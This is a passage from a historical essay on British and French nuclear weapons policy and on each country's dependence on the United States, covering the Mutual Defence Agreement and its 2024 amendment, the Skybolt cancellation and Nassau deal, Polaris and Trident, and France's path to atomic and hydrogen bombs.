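American scientists did not want to adopt any complete British weapon, but they were interested in particular British developments, apparently including work on high explosives and on the neutron sources that start the chain reaction. The commission was reporting to the committee that had just allowed the exchange, so it had some reason to emphasize American gains, but its frankness about the British weapons makes its praise more believable.

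The exchange soon widened. Two Los Alamos scientists watched a large British test at Christmas Island in September, and the Americans invited British observers to their tests in Nevada in October. At a fourth meeting late that month, the two sides compared intelligence on Soviet weapons before test-ban talks with the Soviet Union opened in Geneva.

### Warheads, a submarine and a trade in plutonium

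Britain almost immediately adapted an American design, the Mark 28, instead of turning its own Christmas Island designs into a finished hydrogen bomb. British safety authorities would not accept the Mark 28 as it stood, so engineers at Aldermaston altered it and called the British version Red Snow. Britain made the warheads itself, and the exchange saved it years of development and testing.

The American reactor went into HMS *Dreadnought*, the Royal Navy's first nuclear submarine, launched in October 1960. Because the sale included design information, British industry could build the reactors for later submarines.

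Britain's main offer in return was fissile material. It could produce plutonium in its reactors more easily than it could expand its costly enrichment plant, while the Americans wanted more plutonium and had plenty of enriched uranium. The British government later reported that between 1960 and 1979 it sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received about 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in boosted weapons. The plutonium was enough for roughly 900 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, and was more than 20 times what Canada sold. If Britain had agreed in 1949 to limit its plants, it would have had much less to trade.

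Britain and the United States exchanged most information through joint working groups, each covering a technical subject such as explosives, electronics or plutonium metal. Senior officials reviewed their work at regular "stocktake" meetings. British and American weapon scientists already knew one another well and often identified subjects where cooperation would be useful.

American participants could discuss a new subject only after the president had approved it. Frank Panton, a British official who had worked on atomic intelligence in Washington, recalled that no new approvals came between 1965 and 1971 or 1972. During those years some exchanges stopped, and the Americans limited others to subjects already approved. The agreement remained in force, but the Americans could slow the exchanges without breaking it.

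After the 1958 agreement, Britain still had its own bombers, weapon laboratories and plants, and it could have gone back to its own hydrogen bomb designs at some cost. Holmes's argument that the agreement completely ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent is therefore too strong for 1958. The agreement did give British governments less reason to keep paying for a separate line of development, and they became much more dependent on the United States when they also began to buy American missiles.

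### The 2024 amendment

The rules on exchanging information had no fixed end date, but Article III bis, which covers weapon parts and fissile material, did. The two governments extended the article several times, including to the end of 2014 through a 2004 amendment (Bush, *Message to the Congress of the United States from President Bush*, 2004) and later to the end of 2024. On July 25, 2024, they signed an amendment that removed the end date, which IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) identifies as the key change.

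The amendment also made the rules on naval reactors reciprocal, so Britain may now supply technology to the United States. From 1958, Britain had to compensate the United States for any liability arising from the reactor it bought. The two countries now waive claims against each other instead, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*. The ministry describes the agreement as the basis for maintaining Britain's nuclear weapons safely and reliably.

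In October 2024 Joe Pitt-Rashid, a senior official at the ministry, answered questions about the agreement in the House of Lords, and the transcript is in the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024). He said the ministry had no current plans to send reactor technology to the United States. He acknowledged that more material and goods came to Britain than went the other way. In return, Britain offered the expertise of its scientists at Aldermaston. Pitt-Rashid said the agreement had saved a lot of money, though he could not give a figure, and that no other country had as broad and deep an agreement with the United States.

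The committee was more worried about losing its regular chance to examine the agreement. Pitt-Rashid first described many of the changes as "housekeeping," but withdrew the word under questioning and agreed that the amendment removed a procedural opportunity for scrutiny. David Cullen of the Nuclear Information Service, a British research group, said the aim was to put the agreement "beyond democratic accountability in perpetuity," according to Beyond Nuclear International's *Poodles and puppet masters* (2024). That somewhat overstates the change, because Parliament will still see any future amendment that needs ratification, and the government could choose to report every ten years anyway, as Lord Hannay, a committee member, pointed out. But unless one of the governments wants to change the agreement, Parliament and Congress will have no fixed date for reviewing it.

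Seven members of Parliament also objected that the extension violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The government answered that the treaty prohibits transferring nuclear weapons, which the Mutual Defence Agreement has never allowed. This answers the legal objection better than the political one, since the agreement exists to help Britain keep its weapons. The amendment removed the deadline for transfers, but the two governments must still agree on their quantities, timing and terms, so the United States can still decide how much it helps.

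## Skybolt, Nassau and Britain's dependence on American missiles

By 1960 Britain had its own hydrogen bombs and, through the Mutual Defence Agreement, access to American warhead designs, but it was less sure it could deliver the bombs. Its V-bomber jets had to fly close to their targets, and the air force expected that before the end of the decade Soviet defenses would stop many of them. The government had been developing its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, to solve this problem.

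### Why Britain gave up Blue Streak

Harold Watkinson, the minister of defence, announced on April 13, 1960, that Britain would stop developing Blue Streak as a weapon. He said that missiles at fixed sites had become vulnerable and that mobile platforms could now launch missiles over considerable distances (Hansard, 1960). Two weeks later he put the cost of the whole program, including production and launch sites, at about £500 million (Hansard, April 27). Macmillan later recalled that Britain had spent about £60 million of this, and that in a small, crowded country the sites would have been near towns, where protesters could reach them.

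The military argument was sound, since a Soviet attack could have destroyed the missiles before Britain fired them. But that argument favoured a mobile missile, and Britain was not developing one with a comparable range. It planned instead to buy Skybolt, a ballistic missile that the US Air Force wanted to launch from bombers up to about a thousand nautical miles from their targets. Skybolt would keep the V-bombers useful into the early 1970s, and the Americans would pay for developing it.

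Macmillan settled the matter with Eisenhower at Camp David in late March. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*, the two men discussed it without their aides. Eisenhower then offered in writing to sell Britain Skybolt, without warheads, in 1965 or later, with no special conditions on its use. But the offer was "necessarily dependent" on the missile's successful and timely development. History in Pieces' *Skybolt and Polaris* (2014) reproduces this memorandum and a later understanding between the two countries' defense ministers. The Americans promised "every reasonable effort" to complete Skybolt, and Britain said it intended to order about a hundred if the missile worked and fitted its bombers.

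### What the United States received at Holy Loch

The US Navy was about to deploy Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire underwater. The first Polaris missiles had a fairly short range, so a base in Scotland would save the submarines long voyages across the Atlantic. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, advised Eisenhower to link the two subjects. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower*, he recommended asking Macmillan to confirm that the navy could station its depot ships in Scottish ports.

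In *Memorandum From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Eisenhower welcomed an assurance on the ports "in the same spirit of cooperation" but declined to discuss a separate sale of Polaris to Britain until NATO had settled its own need for missiles. Macmillan was uneasy about his side of the exchange. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, he called the use of Scottish ports "a pretty big decision" that would cause him political trouble. The two governments eventually chose Holy Loch, near Glasgow. Macmillan later joked that it was harder for the philosopher Bertrand Russell and his fellow antinuclear protesters to reach than the site the British had preferred.

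Neither document made the base conditional on delivery of the missile. Britain provided a base the Americans could use almost immediately, in return for a missile that might never work. Macmillan told Kennedy in 1962 that he was relying on a "gentlemen's understanding" rather than on the terms of the agreement. He had little choice, because the terms left the Americans free to cancel the missile.

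### The American case against Skybolt

Skybolt's costs rose quickly. By October 1961 the US Air Force had raised its estimates to $492.6 million for development and about $1.27 billion for production. That December *GAM-87A Skybolt Revised Program* (1961), a memorandum to the secretary of the air force, warned that there were limits to what the country should pay. The memorandum described Skybolt as useful mainly for attacking air defenses and a poor choice for retaliation against cities, because the bombers carrying it might not survive long enough to launch it.

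By the fall of 1962 the United States had better weapons for that purpose, in Polaris and in Minuteman, a missile based in underground silos. Skybolt's first five test launches had failed. On November 7 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recommended canceling it, and he warned the British ambassador soon afterward. Kennedy agreed on November 23.

Macmillan's government suspected another motive, according to the 1995 thesis *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation*. In June McNamara had publicly called small, independent nuclear forces dangerous, expensive and lacking in credibility. Many Conservatives concluded that the Americans were canceling Skybolt to push Britain into giving up its nuclear force.

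The technical and financial case against Skybolt was strong enough to explain the cancellation without such a plot. McNamara expected only 20 to 30 percent of the missiles to work in service, and the air force memorandum shows that doubts about Skybolt's value were a year old. The suspicion was still understandable, since Kennedy told Macmillan at Nassau that American policy had constantly aimed to discredit national nuclear forces, and American officials saw Skybolt's failure as a chance to draw Britain into a shared nuclear force.

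### How each government misread the other

In March 1963 Kennedy asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had studied the presidency, to find out why the Skybolt affair had gone so badly. Neustadt wrote *Report to JFK* (1999) for Kennedy alone, and the government kept it classified for about thirty years. In a later memorandum to the White House, Neustadt (1964) considered whether a Labour government might bring "another 'Skybolt'." He meant a case in which each side worsened a real difference of interest by misreading "the pressures and procedures on the other side."

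The British had been warned about Skybolt but had not taken the warnings seriously. According to informed sources cited in a newspaper report in Papers Past, Peter Thorneycroft, the new minister of defence, had heard clear American doubts in September. Macmillan had heard such doubts from time to time and assumed that rival companies and armed services were spreading them. His assumption was reasonable, since the US navy and air force competed for money, but it was wrong. Julian Amery, the minister of aviation, had visited the Douglas factory where the missile was being developed and come home fairly reassured.

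American officials treated Skybolt largely as a problem of weapons and money, but for Macmillan the future of Britain's nuclear force, and possibly of his government, depended on it. The White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962) records how Kennedy, McNamara and two other officials prepared on December 10 for the London talks. McNamara would present the technical case and tell Thorneycroft that Britain could pay the rest of Skybolt's development cost itself, use an adapted version of the American Hound Dog missile, or join some kind of multilateral force. He did not expect the British to like any of these options. He planned to hold Polaris back as a possible later offer, on condition that it became part of a multilateral force if one was created.

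McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, suspected that the British might not have bought Skybolt anyway, and McNamara largely agreed. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, saw the danger more clearly and wanted a major effort to help Britain with the cost. Kennedy did not want to pay a large share of the cost of a weapon that only the British would use.

Thorneycroft had expected McNamara to offer Polaris when they met in London on December 11, but McNamara presented the three unwelcome choices instead. He had already told reporters about the failed tests. On December 17 Thorneycroft assured the Commons that the Americans could be "in no doubt" about the consequences for Britain (Hansard (1962)). More than a hundred Conservative members signed a motion urging Macmillan to keep Britain an independent nuclear power.

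Kennedy seems to have understood the problem late. Notes of the Nassau talks published by the National Security Archive record that he had not realized how the British would react until he heard that Amery was so upset that he took to his bed. By the time Kennedy reached the Bahamas on December 18, he was willing to pay half of Skybolt's remaining cost, an offer he had been reluctant to make eight days earlier. If McNamara had taken that offer to London, Macmillan might have found it much harder to refuse. By the time of the Nassau talks, both governments had criticized the missile in public.

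### The bargaining at Nassau

Kennedy opened with a good financial offer. Finishing Skybolt would cost about $200 million, and if Britain paid half, it would get the benefit of some $450 million of American work. Macmillan turned the offer down because everyone by now considered the missile late, expensive and unreliable. Thorneycroft rejected Hound Dog because a British bomber carrying it would have had only eighteen inches of clearance at takeoff.

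Macmillan wanted Polaris and argued that it was only a replacement for Skybolt, like changing a lame horse for one that could run. Kennedy replied that the two horses were in different races. Polaris would last far longer than any bomber, and selling it to Britain alone would offend France and encourage West Germany to want nuclear weapons. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, wanted a multilateral force with crews from several countries, none of which could withdraw its ships. Macmillan did not think a country would be satisfied with supplying one sailor in fifteen.

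Macmillan then said that without American help, Britain could build its own missiles and conventionally powered submarines to carry them. He thought this would take about six years, require higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, and cause a deep rift with the United States. He also admitted "an error of judgment" in not going on with the British missile. The threat was only partly credible, since Britain had just given up Blue Streak largely because it cost too much. But Kennedy had to consider the political damage as well as the chance of a British missile.

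On December 20, according to the Office of the Historian, Macmillan called the whole thing "ridiculous," because a handful of British submarines would add little to forces that could already blow up the world. He wanted them partly for dignity and partly so that nobody could threaten Britain with impunity, as Khrushchev had during the Suez crisis. He would put the entire force at NATO's disposal, but it had to remain the Queen's. He refused an American text that did not say so, warned of an "agonizing reappraisal" of British policy, and insisted on the words "supreme national interest," which Kennedy accepted.

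Kennedy later had Thompson explain the decision to the Soviet ambassador, and Thompson recorded the message in *Memorandum for the Files*. Kennedy believed that refusing Britain a substitute for Skybolt would have led it to make its own missile, free of NATO controls and perhaps in partnership with France, and that West Germany might then have tried to do the same. He had an obvious interest in presenting the sale to Moscow as restraint, but he was supplying an ally to keep some influence over what it built, which was the opposite of Congress's reasoning in 1946.

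### The terms

*Communiqué of John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan on nuclear defence systems* (Kennedy and Macmillan, 1962) contains the text of the agreement. The United States would supply Polaris missiles without warheads "on a continuing basis." Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign the force to NATO, which would choose its targets. Both governments would use their "best endeavours" to create a multilateral NATO force.

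Britain would use its submarines to defend the alliance in all circumstances "except where Her Majesty's Government may decide that supreme national interests are at stake." The British government alone would decide when this exception applied, and the exception was very broad, because a government would hardly consider firing nuclear weapons over anything less. The American condition also proved weak, because the other allies showed little enthusiasm for the multilateral force and the idea was fading by 1965. When the Polaris submarines entered service from 1968, they came under NATO's plans, but with British crews and under British command.

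The detailed contract followed on April 6, 1963. Under the UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), Britain could buy as many missiles as it required, along with launching equipment, fire control and navigation systems, spare parts, training and the use of American test ranges. American factories would make the British missiles on the same production lines and to the same standards as the American ones. The Press' *Polaris Pact* (1963) reported that Britain planned to buy between 64 and 100 missiles for four submarines. Each submarine would carry sixteen, so 64 missiles would fill all the launch tubes once.

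Britain would pay the normal American contract price, charges for overheads and transport, and a 5 percent surcharge toward research and development. It would also pay the full cost of any work done specially for it and compensate the United States for certain unusually hazardous risks. Britain could not give another country access to the missiles or to information about them without American consent. The contract incorporated the Nassau terms on NATO and supreme national interests and had no end date.

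### A bargain or a form of subordination?

Britain got Polaris at a very good price. Thorneycroft told the cabinet in January 1963 that it would save Britain about $800 million in research and development, and later writers have called the deal almost the bargain of the century. Polaris was also a better weapon than Skybolt. A submerged submarine was much harder for an enemy to find than an airfield, and Polaris stayed in British service until 1996, long after Skybolt would have been obsolete.

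Critics were more concerned with how the purchase affected Britain's standing. On December 14, 1962, before the Nassau meeting, The Spectator (1962) suggested that France might conclude from Britain's dependence on Skybolt that an independent nuclear power had to make its own weapons, and that Britain had been foolish to abandon Blue Streak. Some of Macmillan's ministers worried that relying on the United States would reduce British influence. Harold Wilson, the Labour leader, said in October 1964 that the British deterrent was neither independent, nor British, nor a deterrent, but he kept Polaris after winning the election that month.

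Macmillan had assured Kennedy that a Polaris deal would have "absolutely none" of the feared effect on Britain's application to join the European Common Market. But in January 1963 de Gaulle vetoed the application and gave the Nassau agreement as one of his main reasons, though he might well have vetoed it anyway.

Both sides had valid points. A British missile would have cost far more and arrived later, and Britain might have abandoned it, as it had Blue Streak. But the lower price meant depending on the United States, which had shown only weeks before that it would cancel a weapon when its own needs changed.

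### Independence of decision and independence of supply

A country has independence of decision if it can fire its weapons without another government's permission, and independence of supply if it can keep them working without another government's help. Britain secured independence of decision at Nassau. It owned its warheads, whereas the American warheads assigned to Canadian forces stayed in American custody, and the sales agreement gave Washington no key to Britain's weapons or veto over their use. *Minute from Rowland to Barwick*, an Australian official's assessment of the agreement, accordingly credited Britain with "some independent nuclear power."

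Britain had much less independence of supply, although the sales agreement gave it the drawings it needed to maintain and repair the missiles. In the 1970s the Americans replaced their own Polaris missiles with newer ones, while Britain wanted to be able to get past the missile defenses around Moscow. Scowcroft (1973), in *British SLBM Upgrade*, told Henry Kissinger that the British were considering four options and that the president had authorized him to offer them all. Britain chose Chevaline, a system of decoys and hardened warheads, which it developed in secret under four successive governments. It later had to pay American companies to make new rocket motors for a missile that the US Navy no longer used.

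American help also limited whom else Britain could work with. Comments on the cabinet papers published by the British Academy call cooperation with Washington "always far the greater prize" compared with a French partnership, but acknowledge that it brought constraints, which in theory applied to both partners. The writer doubted that the Americans had observed them as carefully as the British had.

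In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government decided to replace Polaris with Trident, another American submarine missile, and the two governments extended the 1963 agreement to cover it. Two years later Britain switched to a more advanced version, Trident II, so that it would have the same missile as the US Navy. It also decided to have the missiles serviced in the United States, which was cheaper than building new facilities in Scotland.

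| | Polaris | Trident |
|---|---|---|
| In British service | 1968 to 1996 | Since 1994 |
| Submarines | Built in Britain | Built in Britain |
| Missiles | Bought from the United States | Drawn from a pool shared with the US Navy |
| Main missile maintenance | Coulport, Scotland | Kings Bay, Georgia |
| Warheads | Built in Britain | Built in Britain, with some American non-nuclear parts |

Britain became more dependent on the United States for its supply of missiles when it moved to Trident. It owns a share of a pool shared with the United States rather than particular missiles, and its submarines collect them from Kings Bay. The British government has long maintained that this dependence does not affect its control over the missiles' use. Only the prime minister can authorize a launch, the order travels through British equipment with British codes, and the missile does not need American satellites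 to find its target. No public evidence suggests that the United States could stop a British submarine at sea from firing.

Aldermaston builds and maintains the British warhead, but the government has acknowledged buying some non-nuclear components from the United States because they cost less. The next British warhead has to fit an American reentry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. In 2020 Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, asked members of Congress to fund the American W93 warhead, writing that their support was critical to Britain's own replacement program.

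### Could Britain manage without American help?

This became an urgent political question in March 2025, when the Trump administration temporarily stopped military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Some British politicians and former officials asked whether Washington, having done that to a country at war, could also stop servicing Trident.

The best-known estimate comes from the Trident Commission, a cross-party inquiry, which judged in 2014 that if the United States withdrew all cooperation, the British nuclear force would probably last for months rather than years. More optimistic analysts point out that the missiles already aboard British submarines would not stop working immediately. With careful use of spare parts, Britain might keep a submarine on patrol for several years.

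The estimates differ partly because they assume different kinds of cutoff. If the Americans closed Kings Bay to British submarines but still sold spare parts, Britain would have time to improvise. If they also withheld parts, software and technical advice, the force would become unreliable much sooner, and Britain would have trouble knowing how unreliable it was. A few years of declining readiness seems more likely than a sudden end, but nobody outside the two governments can check this properly.

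Britain could not build a replacement in that time. It has not made a long-range ballistic missile since Blue Streak, and a new one would probably take well over a decade and cost tens of billions of pounds. Buying French missiles would mean redesigning its submarines' launch tubes and would only replace one foreign supplier with another. Supporters of the present arrangement add that the Americans also benefit, since both navies are using a jointly designed missile compartment in their next submarines. A complete cutoff would disrupt American programs too, though much less than British ones.

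The British government has responded by spending more on its own warheads and strengthening its ties with the United States and France, but these measures do not give it another source of missiles. In June 2025 it promised £15 billion for its warhead program. The same month it announced it would buy twelve American F-35A aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs that would remain under American control. In July Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, though each would still decide for itself whether to use its own.

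## France's nuclear force, 1945 to the 1970s

France built for itself most of what Britain bought from the United States. It designed its own warheads and missiles, tested a bomb in 1960 and had missile submarines at sea by the early 1970s. No American president had promised France nuclear cooperation during the war, so it had no agreement to appeal to. A few French scientists had worked in the Montreal laboratory and wanted to take their knowledge home.

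### What the Montreal scientists could tell Paris

Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team had filed three secret patents in May 1939, one of them on explosive charges. When Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski took the team's work to Britain in 1940, they tried to protect French interests in any future atomic industry. But by 1943 they were working for Britain, and under that year's Quebec Agreement, Britain could not tell other countries about the atomic project without American consent.

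Charles de Gaulle learned about the secret Manhattan Project a year before Hiroshima, when he visited Canada in July 1944 as head of the French provisional government. According to the official history by CEA (2025), the French atomic energy commission, Jules Guéron and other French scientists told him how far the project had got.

Halban caused an open quarrel later in 1944, when he went to liberated Paris with British approval and talked to Joliot-Curie. When Halban returned to London, General Groves had his agents question him closely. Groves concluded that France had gained far more leverage than its early patents justified. *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion to anything* quotes Groves's memoir.

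Groves had some reason to be angry, since Joliot-Curie had joined a Communist-inspired resistance movement and the British had let Halban, one of their employees, brief him. But Groves probably overestimated the damage. Halban's specialty was heavy-water reactors, scientists at the Montreal laboratory knew nothing about the plants at Hanford, and none of the French scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

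On October 12, 1945, de Gaulle reminded reporters that Frenchmen had done some of the first work toward the bomb. Six days later his government founded the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, or CEA, to develop atomic energy for science, industry and national defense. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) describes weapons as one of the CEA's specific purposes, but the founding decree only left open the possibility of weapons work. Pierre Billaud, who joined the weapons program in 1954, was writing with hindsight.

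Joliot-Curie directed the CEA's scientific work, and Auger, Goldschmidt and Kowarski sat on its scientific committee. In 1948 they started ZOE, a small reactor that used uranium oxide and heavy water. Goldschmidt had specialized in extracting plutonium during the war, and American officials could not take that knowledge back. In 1949 the CEA isolated its first milligram of plutonium from ZOE's fuel.

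### Plutonium before a decision

In 1948 prospectors also discovered a rich uranium deposit at La Crouzille in the Limousin, beyond the reach of the Anglo-American effort to buy up the world's ore. Without domestic uranium, the French program would have been much easier for the United States to obstruct. *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1964) attributes France's turn to weapons in 1954 to discoveries of ore, but that explanation is too simple, because the turn came six years after the discovery at La Crouzille.

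Félix Gaillard, a young politician whom Goldschmidt had interested in atomic energy, drew up a five-year plan that parliament approved in July 1952. It provided 38 billion francs, about $109 million at the official rate, for graphite reactors at Marcoule in the Rhône valley. The reactors would run on natural uranium and make plutonium. France had no enrichment plant and the Americans were not sharing the technology, so American exclusivity favored plutonium, the most direct route to a bomb. Britain had chosen plutonium partly for the same reasons.

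The government presented the plan as civil, and it partly was, since two of the three reactors eventually supplied electricity to the national grid. But Gaillard said it would be odd for France to rule out nuclear weapons on principle when so many other countries were making them. The first reactor started in 1956 and made about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for one or two bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

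By then the program had lost its main opponent of military work, Joliot-Curie, a Communist whom the government had dismissed in 1950. Pierre Guillaumat, an engineer who became the CEA's administrator in 1951, was much more willing to keep the military option open.

### The road to the test of 1960

German rearmament turned this option into a political question. In 1952 France signed a treaty to create a European army that would include German soldiers. Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 : la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire* notes that the treaty would have limited plutonium production to 500 grams a year, about a twentieth of what the first reactor at Marcoule later made. The French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954. In October Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister, accepted a West German army inside NATO, while West Germany promised not to make atomic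 weapons on its territory, so a French bomb would keep France's status above West Germany's.

In late December Mendès France chaired a meeting of ministers and officials about the bomb. Indian Defence Review, like many other accounts, says this was when France decided to build one. The CEA says only that he started the decision-making process. The CEA's account is safer, because Mendès France later maintained that he had authorized only preparatory work, and his government fell within six weeks. But on December 28 the CEA gained a five-person Bureau of General Studies to prepare a bomb test.

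This office survived the frequent changes of government because the CEA had unusual administrative independence. In May 1955 the defense minister and the minister responsible for the CEA agreed that the CEA would develop the weapons, and the armed forces began transferring money to it. Guillaumat also resisted an early plan for Euratom, the European atomic community, under which France would have needed other members' consent to make a bomb.

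After the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt in the fall of 1956, many French leaders concluded that they could not rely on American protection, according to EurAsian Times (2026). The article dates a wider agreement between the CEA and the defense ministry to November 30, a few weeks after the Suez crisis. Theatrum Belli dates an agreement to February 5, before the crisis, and the CEA's history gives only the year. The November date is probably right, and it fits Prime Minister Guy Mollet's change of mind, since he had taken office skeptical of a French bomb. By then the weapons office was nearly two years old and the first reactor at Marcoule was already running, but the program had been cautious, and Suez made France's commitment to it firm.

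In April 1958 Gaillard, by then prime minister, ordered the CEA to be ready for a test in the first quarter of 1960. His government fell a few days later. De Gaulle returned to power in June and confirmed the order. *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests* records that his government set the test for the same quarter on July 22. The bomb exploded at Reggane in the Algerian Sahara on February 13, 1960, with a yield of about 65 kilotons, more than twice that of Britain's first bomb. De Gaulle declared France "stronger and prouder," according to Physics Today's *France goes nuclear* (2015). He had founded the CEA and given the program a doctrine, but the governments he despised had built the plants, created the weapons office and ordered the test.

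The American refusal to share nuclear information does not seem to have directly prompted any of these decisions. Vaïsse (1992) concludes in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)* that competition among allies influenced France more than any enemy threat did. In 1952 France's main aims were to produce energy and keep its options open. Germany mattered most in 1954, and distrust of Washington after Suez. France cared about its rank throughout, especially because Britain already had the bomb. An American offer to share information in 1954 would have made a French bomb cheaper without removing any of these motives, and might well have led to one sooner.

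### What Washington would share

Under the American law of July 1958, France could not receive warhead designs, weapon parts or fissile material for weapons, because it had not made the required "substantial progress" on its own. It could receive training information and, like Canada, use warheads that stayed in American custody. In 1961 France and the United States signed an agreement to share restricted data and classified equipment with French NATO forces in France and Germany. The Office of the Historian describes the agreement's purpose as improving those forces' training and readiness with nuclear weapons.

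The United States also agreed in 1959 to sell France enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor, but it did not provide the reactor design that Britain received. TIME reported that when an American administration later considered selling France a nuclear submarine, Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, objected to giving secrets to countries "whose political structure is unstable." That description was fair of France before 1958 but less so afterward, although the Algerian war had brought the army close to rebellion more than once.

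De Gaulle wanted more than technical help. In September 1958 he proposed to Eisenhower and Macmillan that the United States, Britain and France jointly decide political questions affecting world security and draw up common strategic plans, including for the use of nuclear weapons. This three-power directorate would have given France a say over American bombs, much like the one Churchill had obtained at Quebec in 1943 and Britain had surrendered in 1948. Eisenhower replied politely that he could not set up a formal body that bypassed the other allies.

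Eisenhower had good reasons to reject de Gaulle's proposal, since Italy and West Germany would have resented it and no president was likely to accept a foreign veto. De Gaulle may have expected the refusal. In March 1959 he withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO command, and he later cited the rejection when he loosened other ties with the alliance.

France's 1960 test did not change American policy. TIME reported that Washington was still not convinced it should share its secrets, and quoted Raymond Aron's doubt that a second-rate arsenal could support ambitious diplomacy. Britain's tests had helped it gain access to American laboratories in 1958, but France lacked Britain's wartime ties and range of tested weapons.

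### Kennedy's offer and de Gaulle's answer

Kennedy agreed at Nassau in December 1962 to sell Polaris missiles to Britain, then offered them to France on similar terms. De Gaulle rejected the offer at a press conference on January 14, 1963.

His practical argument was that France had neither submarines to launch Polaris nor hydrogen warheads to fit it, and that the missile might be out of date by the time it had both. Similar terms were worth much less to France than to Britain because Britain already made its own warheads with the help of American designs, whereas Kennedy had not clearly offered France such help, and Congress would probably have objected if he had.

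De Gaulle also objected to the command arrangements. Under the Nassau terms, France would have had to place its force in a multilateral NATO structure and could take it back only in a supreme emergency. He doubted that any government could separate its weapons from foreign commands and communications during a nuclear war. This fear proved exaggerated for Britain, whose commanders kept full control of the submarines. He said little about Britain's dependence on American factories, which has lasted much longer.

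At the same press conference, de Gaulle rejected Britain's application to join the Common Market. In CEA's *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle* (2025), the historian Frédéric Gloriant treats the two refusals as a double veto of British and American initiatives. Eight days later, de Gaulle signed a friendship treaty with West Germany. Some American officials had hoped he would explore Kennedy's terms further, but he preferred the political effect of a clean break.

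### The computer embargo

American policy toward France then became stricter than the law required. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* of April 20, 1964, ordered agencies not to assist French warheads or strategic delivery systems. It covered government exchanges, commercial sales and deals through third parties if they would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of the French force, or identify the United States as a major supplier. The order singled out an ally because of its current policy, whereas Congress had excluded every country in 1946.

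American officials held back advanced computers that France wanted, including Control Data's 6600, then the fastest in the world. Bomb designers use such computers to simulate how an explosion develops, which saves time and reduces the number of tests needed.

The order still left room for judgment. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk considered two computer sales and a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. He favored supplying the uranium because the 1959 agreement covered it, and refusing would cause only "minor technical inconvenience" while looking like a broken promise. No agreement covered the computers, and Rusk wanted more time to decide whether blocking them would hamper the French enough to justify interfering with trade.

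Henry Fowler, the American treasury secretary, later stated the ban in letters to Michel Debré, the French finance minister. Fowler argued that exporting such machines for weapons work could violate the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests, because its members had promised not to encourage them. In 1975, White House officials found little basis for this reading. It was more plausible in the 1960s, when France had not signed the treaty and was testing above ground in Polynesia.

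In July 1966 de Gaulle's government adopted the Plan Calcul, a program to create a national computer industry. It merged French manufacturers into a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique, and supported it with subsidies and government orders. The embargo, often cited as the reason for the plan, did contribute to it by showing that the United States could limit what French laboratories were able to calculate by refusing a license. But General Electric had already taken control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964, and officials were worried about the whole electronics industry. The government would probably have adopted a similar plan without the embargo, though with less urgency and less support from de Gaulle.

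The plan failed to replace American machines for weapons work. The new company's first large computer was an American design made under license, and within a decade the government merged the firm with an American-linked competitor. By 1975 the CEA's weapons designers had ordered another Control Data machine, the 7600.

### Did the embargo delay the hydrogen bomb?

France tested its first hydrogen bomb on August 24, 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic bomb. Britain had needed about five years and China less than three. According to Billaud and Journé, France took longer because its designers lacked an idea for the bomb and, until 1966, official support, rather than because of the embargo. The designers already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch at Limeil, their laboratory near Paris.

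The defense ministry repeatedly refused to pay for research on hydrogen weapons because it wanted simpler warheads for its bombers and missiles. De Gaulle was relaxed about this in 1962, remarking that such things took a long time. In 1965 he realized that China would have a hydrogen bomb before France, and in January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968. His ministers then harassed the scientists and replaced several of their leaders, including Billaud.

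The designers at first put the fusion fuel against a fission bomb, which heated the fuel before it was dense enough to burn well. In April 1967 Michel Carayol proposed separating the two and using X-rays from the fission stage to compress the fuel first, essentially the principle American designers had found in 1951. His colleagues paid little attention until September, when Sir William Cook, a former head of British hydrogen bomb research, passed a hint through the French embassy in London that confirmed the idea. Billaud thinks the hint saved only a month or two, because the CEA had already scheduled a test of Carayol's design. He is almost certain that the British government approved the contact, hoping to soften de Gaulle's opposition to Britain's entry into the Common Market. De Gaulle nevertheless vetoed British entry again that November.

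Billaud had a stake in blaming his superiors, but China's success supports his view that a lack of American computers was not the main obstacle. Chinese designers built a hydrogen bomb without any. Limeil's scientists did quarrel over computing time in 1965, and a faster computer would have eased that, but it would not have given them Carayol's idea. The embargo probably delayed France by months at most.

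### The secret American help

In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that the United States had secretly helped the French nuclear force since 1973. His article in *Foreign Policy*, "The Covert French Connection," drew on interviews with former officials. According to History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance for French Nuclear* (2011), declassified papers have since shown that the help began in 1970 or 1971. Tertrais (2011), in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, says that in 1970 Nixon made the strategic decision to help.

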